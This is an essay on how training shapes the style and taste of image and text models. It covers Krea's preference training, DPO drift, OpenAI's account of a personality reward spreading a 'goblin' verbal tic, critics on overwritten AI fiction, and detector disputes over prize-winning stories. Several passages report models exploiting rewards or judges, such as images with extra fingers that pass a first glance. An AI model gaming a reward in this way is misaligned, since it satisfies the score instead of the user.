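*The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), a blog post, quotes Krea's account at length. Krea argued that developers had concentrated on things they could measure, such as legible text and whether a model can show a horse riding an astronaut. It also blamed LAION's predictor, which many developers use to select training images, and found that it favours pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Krea considered such predictors useful for removing bad pictures, but not for finding good ones. Sibley similarly thought that rules could exclude some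 aesthetic descriptions but never establish one.

Krea also criticised pooled preference data. It gave the example of one user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model could learn to please either of them, but Krea argued that one trained on both users' choices would be "not biased enough to make either party happy".

Pooling the preferences of two groups can produce the larger group's favourite rather than a compromise. Krea's argument works better when there are many small groups. If ten equally large groups each love a different style and all rank the same bland picture second, that picture beats any one of the ten styles in nine comparisons out of ten.

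Krea's remedy was to train for one taste. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes the steps. Krea started with a version of FLUX that had not yet acquired a strong style, and fine-tuned it on hand-picked images and some pictures from its earlier model, Krea 1. It then applied a form of preference optimisation, using preferences it had collected internally to express one aesthetic direction. The whole process used fewer than a million images. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarises Krea's reasoning that pretraining should cover as many styles as possible and later training should deliberately narrow the model towards one.

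The blog post compares FLUX.1 Krea with OpenAI's image generator on three prompts. Its author thought OpenAI's images followed the prompts more closely, but Krea's looked better and less artificial. This is one person's opinion of three pairs of images, and even a large blind test would not show which change removed the artificial look, because Krea changed the starting model, the example images and the preference data at the same time. The hand-picked photographs may have mattered more than the raters' shared taste.

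Krea has since changed its emphasis, and Krea 2 is meant to cover many styles. Lee and colleagues criticise other systems for converging on a few. They removed AI-generated images from Krea 2's pretraining data because they found that even a small proportion biased the results. They still use aesthetic scores, and the main influence on Krea 2's final stage of training is a reward model fitted to preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. Like Hong and colleagues, they found that the image model learned to make pictures that looked fine at first glance but had extra fingers or distorted text, so they trained a separate judge to catch these faults.

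Krea also describes a problem with DPO, whose loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected examples. If the preferred picture's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 9, the gap widens by 4 and the loss improves, even though the better picture has become less likely. The lost probability goes to pictures that nobody compared. In Krea's runs this drift eventually produced visible artefacts, so Krea changed the loss to limit it.

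### From pictures to prose

That calculation isn't specific to images, so DPO can also make a good story less likely while appearing to learn from it. *Epistemic calibration* points out that someone who picks the more detailed of two pictures doesn't necessarily want every picture to be as detailed as possible. The same is true of similes in stories.

Emu's method is harder to transfer to fiction, because people can judge a picture in seconds but need much longer to read a story. If Meta's annotators spent five seconds on each of the 200,000 images they received, the first round of human selection would take about 280 hours. Reading 200,000 short stories at 20 minutes each would take about 67,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Magazine editors and prize juries have already done much of this selection for fiction, but for their own purposes and according to their own tastes,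 so their choices are only a partial substitute.

Fine-tuning on 100 stories would also probably improve a model's fiction less than fine-tuning on 100 images improved Emu's pictures. Lighting, colour and contrast affect most of a picture, so each example offers plenty of evidence about them, and the model could already produce them before fine-tuning. Well-chosen stories could probably shift a model's sentences and vocabulary in the same way. But they offer much less evidence about plot, and fine-tuning that mainly selects among existing abilities won't help much if the model can't yet plan a plot.

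The extra fingers suggest a similar problem for judges. A person who looks closely at a picture will notice a sixth finger, and a developer can train a judge to look for it. The equivalent fault in a story may be a character who knows something in chapter nine that nobody has told her, and a judge can't find that fault by reading any single page.

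## What released models and their makers' accounts show

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of training and compared the results. A released model has been through many kinds of training, and its maker rarely discloses them all. Users' complaints about such a model's prose show that a fault got past the maker's tests. They don't show how common the fault is, because few people post answers that read well, and users can only guess at its cause. In April 2026, however, OpenAI published an investigation of one odd habit of its own models, with internal figures from their training.

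### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. A single mention in an answer was harmless, and OpenAI wasn't alarmed. A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins so often that users and staff complained.

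ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called Nerdy, which came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The instructions explain part of this, since they asked for playful language. To find the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward in that training, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, unintentionally tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward resembles the hypothetical judge that gives extra points for one ornate phrase.

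OpenAI describes how such a habit can feed on itself:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often.
4. Developers use some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the model still more likely to produce the tic.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of creatures increased in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so a habit learned in one can easily appear in the other. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and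 gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

Training on examples thus reinforced a habit that training on a score had started. A model fine-tuned on responses that often mention goblins learns to mention them about as often, whether or not any reward still favours them. The problem here was the choice of examples, since novels by good writers would have taught the model different habits and probably fewer mentions of goblins. OpenAI reports no training run without the affected examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the spread they caused.

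OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

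Outsiders can't check these figures, and a rise of 175% doesn't show how many responses contained a goblin. But OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, and its account is the most detailed any developer has given of a reward spoiling a released model's style. The fault was unusually easy to trace because staff could search for the word "goblin". They couldn't have found a preference for neat endings that way. Even so, people noticed the goblins before any of OpenAI's evaluations detected them.

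### Tricks that work the first time

Critics have described a larger fault of the same kind in fiction. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a short story by an unreleased model that he called "really good" at creative writing. His prompt asked for a metafictional literary story about AI and grief, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *hydrogen jukeboxes*, gave the same prompt to DeepSeek's R1 model and found the two stories strikingly alike.

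Both models relied on what nostalgebraist, borrowing a term from the poet Allen Ginsberg, called the "eyeball kick", a flashy image that impresses the reader immediately. In one story, a jar of someone's laughter breaks and the sound collects on the floor like amber. Joining something abstract to something solid can work the first time, but R1 did it over and over. It also kept reusing shadows, echoes and whispers, and sentences of the form "not this, but that". Another critic, in a comment on the blog justismills, suggested retelling R1's plots in plain language, and found that almost nothing was left of them.

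The two companies had presumably not copied each other, so nostalgebraist guessed at "convergent evolution". Perhaps any developer who optimises in the most obvious way for people's judgements of literary quality ends up with this style. The models might instead have picked it up from similar training data.

This is good literary criticism, but it isn't measurement. The post lists many examples from both models, chosen because they showed the tics, but it doesn't count how often the tics occur or include a comparison by readers who didn't know the source. Not all readers agreed with it, since the novelist Jeanette Winterson liked the OpenAI story. However, optimising a judge's score did lead to overwritten stories in Damani and colleagues' experiment, which makes the guess about R1 more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

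In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander turned the criticism into a theory of taste. He argues that an artist with poor taste overuses easy tricks that nearly everyone likes at first but that people with long experience of the art find irritating. An artist with good taste, he says, holds these back so that the audience can attend to subtler things. He sees the same sort of trick in the bright colours, sugary juice and very loud song about a train that his small children love.

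He attributes R1's style to limited ability combined with pressure to impress. He thinks the model probably learned from raters with little training, and that a few memorable words and a formula for similes were the easiest way to please them. Part of this explanation is doubtful because he calls R1 a small model, when at 671 billion parameters it was one of the largest open models of its time. His account of the raters is also an assumption.

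The theory's more useful idea is that a reader's verdict depends on how much similar work she has read. A rater who sees one pair of stories has no chance to tire of the model's habits. A developer could test this by asking the same people for their preferences before and after they read twenty of the model's stories. If Alexander is right, the eyeball kicks would lose much of their appeal, and a score fitted to first impressions would measure the wrong thing for regular users.

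Alexander doubts that refined taste is worth having. He suspects that his daughter enjoys her train song more than he has ever enjoyed anything, and that people of taste spend most of their time complaining. If so, a model that pleases inexperienced readers is working as it should, and expert readers want a different product. He accepts that the best human poets have something that competent verse lacks. He says that if he could list what it is, R1 could memorise the list, but he can't, and Sibley would have said that no such list exists.

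### Why developers have neglected prose

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes Interconnects, blames the training process as a whole more than any one judge. Developers optimise for many things together, including helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is easily lost among them. They design for the average user, which makes the writing less distinctive. The people who write and rate training data are often paid by the item, so they lose money on a rich answer that takes longer to write or read. Training also picks up easier signals, such as length and flattery. Developers teach models to be neutral on many subjects, but Lambert thinks the best writing has a clear opinion.

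He adds that developers have no commercial reason to change. He says GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better prose, but OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and uneconomic. In his view, no company would give up ability in mathematics or coding for better prose, and most users want to extract information quickly, which good prose can make harder.

Lambert writes from experience and offers no experiment. He says that models with only pretraining can write very well, though unreliably, and that the familiar chatbot style comes almost entirely from later training. That fits the studies in which later training reduced variety. He also says that many of his colleagues prefer models that score lower on popular preference leaderboards. That fits Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that their judge, which had learned from experts, failed to predict general users' votes.

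Lambert would get good prose by giving a model a strong personality, with opinions it states boldly. He thinks this needs a new training process from start to finish, not just a light adjustment at the end. OpenAI's goblins are a warning, because they were a verbal tic that came from rewarding a personality. That personality, Nerdy, was optional, so its failure doesn't refute Lambert, but a developer who wants a model to have a voice must still find a way to specify one. Training on examples by a single writer with a strong voice would avoid having to score it, at the risk that the model would learn the writer's mannerisms first.

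### What companies said about taste in 2026

Fast Company Middle East's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes several companies that, by August 2026, were selling expert judgement on matters of taste to AI developers or using it themselves. Surge, which supplies training data to leading laboratories, employs poets and other published writers to compare and comment on pairs of outputs. Contra Labs recruits designers, writers and video editors for similar work, at roughly 50 to 250 dollars an hour. Taste Labs has raised 18.5 million dollars to collect experts' annotations, starting with design.

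Other companies rely more on examples. Figma, which makes design software, collects work that its designers consider "great" or "good" and uses it for further training. Krea has gathered millions of references covering film angles, printing techniques and building materials. It also gets feedback from the architecture firm Henning Larsen, so it uses both examples and feedback, as it did for Krea 2.

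The companies disagree about what this can achieve. Edwin Chen, Surge's chief executive, thinks models with taste are inevitable and very close. Ben Huffman, who runs Contra, thinks a model can learn from experts' preferences but will never make anything truly tasteful and new, because it has no pulse. Both have a business to promote, and neither offers a test that could settle the question. Nick Heiner, who heads Surge's work on reinforcement learning environments, is the most informative. He points out that the result depends on whom the company hires, how it words their instructions, whose verdicts count for more and who reviews the reviewers. In hiring, the company faces Hume's problem of choosing the judges. All of these are decisions of taste, and managers who may not be experts in the art make many of them.

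The laboratories mostly talk about taste in office work. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.7 was "more tasteful and creative" in professional tasks and produced better interfaces, slides and documents. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, OpenAI promises stronger visual judgement in websites and games, and documents that match the user's style. The results tables include internal design tasks, on which Astra scored 50.0% and the previous model 47.4%, but no score for fiction or prose quality.

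OpenAI is more candid in its advice to developers. *Using GPT-6* warns that Astra may repeat the same phrases across sessions and tends towards lists and tables. Its suggested prompt for reducing stock phrases forbids "delve", several ways of announcing a conclusion, and the construction "This isn't about X. It's about Y." That construction is close to the pattern critics had noticed in R1 a year and a half earlier. Like the ban on goblins in Codex, the prompt is a list of things to avoid. It may remove the listed phrases, but it leaves the model's underlying preferences unchanged.

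Makers of writing software have more interest in fiction, though they also sell access to the models they review. Sudowrite's *New AI Model* (2026), posted two days after Astra's launch, found the model's prose "a bit more human" than that of earlier GPT models and reserved judgement on long fiction. Novelcrafter's *Opus 5 for writers* reports that Claude Opus 5 followed a requested style for a few hundred words and then drifted. Even with a style guide written for it, the model returned to its usual style by the end of the passage. This is one reviewer's experience, and it concerns prompting rather than training.

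A laboratory can also publish a sample and let readers judge it. Anthropic chose to show a Claude Mythos story about a sign painter, which is reproduced by Coagulopath, the critic who analysed R1's plots. But readers can't tell from one story, even a good one, whether the model's next ten would be the same story with only the character's trade changed.

### Prize-winning stories and a detector

In 2026, people claimed that a language model had written winning entries for several literary prizes. Most of the claims relied on Pangram, the detector that had correctly identified the human text in every pair of the Synthetic Mirror dataset.

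The Commonwealth Short Story Prize announced five regional winners in May. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) recounts that the judges had praised the winning Caribbean story for its "lyrical precision" and restrained voice. Readers online then said it sounded like ChatGPT, and the AI detector Pangram labelled it entirely AI-written. The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* got the same result from Pangram, but QuillBot's detector gave a zero likelihood that AI wrote it.

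Writing for the foundation that runs the prize, Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, reported that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI. The foundation interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. In June, Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, announced that the foundation was satisfied that none of the winning stories had been written with AI. It had not used detectors, because they raise questions of consent and ownership for unpublished work and can't give conclusive proof. The Caribbean winner later won the overall prize.

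The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar dispute in October, when The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged nearly all of the winning story. The author denied using AI. The prize's organisers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and had an independent forensic investigator analyse the drafts, four documents representing up to 27 hours of work. On 11 November they announced that they had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that publishers and shortlisted writers will have to make declarations about AI.

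In France, a first novel was withdrawn from the Goncourt over similar allegations, which its author denies (MyJoyOnline, *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*). The Algorithmic Bridge, an essay hostile to the accused writers, says that investigators found traces of AI in the metadata of some documents and that the publisher stopped working with the author. It also describes a Spanish case in which El País obtained a 99% AI score for the winner of the Almadía Ventosa-Arrufat novel prize, and critics accused the newspaper of irresponsible journalism.

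Pangram's supporters have a serious argument. The Algorithmic Bridge gives Pangram's false-alarm rate as one in 24,000 and reports that it classed all 25 earlier Caine winners as human. Pangram also flagged no Commonwealth winners for 13 years, then four in 2025 and 2026. With five winners a year and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in those two years would be about one in 2,400.

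But that rate may not apply to recent prize fiction, and the errors may not be independent. Writers who learned formal, ornate English at school may write like the models, and Alexander quotes a Kenyan essayist who says this of himself. The earlier Caine winners are evidence against a general bias of this kind, but most of them wrote before people read much chatbot prose, and people may pick up phrases from what they read. In Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation*, the Caine winner also objected that nearly all the prominent accusations had been against writers who are not white. Both prizes that reviewed the drafts cleared the writers, and a detector's score is not enough to overturn those findings.

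If the labels were nevertheless right, they would be a problem for anyone who trusts expert juries to recognise good writing by people. At least seven people read each Commonwealth winner, and there were more than 7,800 entries. Even then, the result would not show that juries prefer AI-written stories. If one of a prize's five winners was AI-written, AI-written entries won at the same rate as the others if they made up 20% of entries, but at about 12 times the rate if they made up only 2%. No prize's organisers know this share. An entrant could also have generated fifty stories, picked the best and revised it, in which case much of the taste would be human.

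A jury also reads each story on its own, among hundreds by different people, and an eyeball kick works best in that setting. A developer who hired the same jury to score a model's stories one at a time would have the same problem. The experts might need to read many of the model's stories in a row before their scores were safe to train on.

If the labels were wrong, the critics would have something to learn, because some of them were certain that a machine had written sentences a person had spent 27 hours on.
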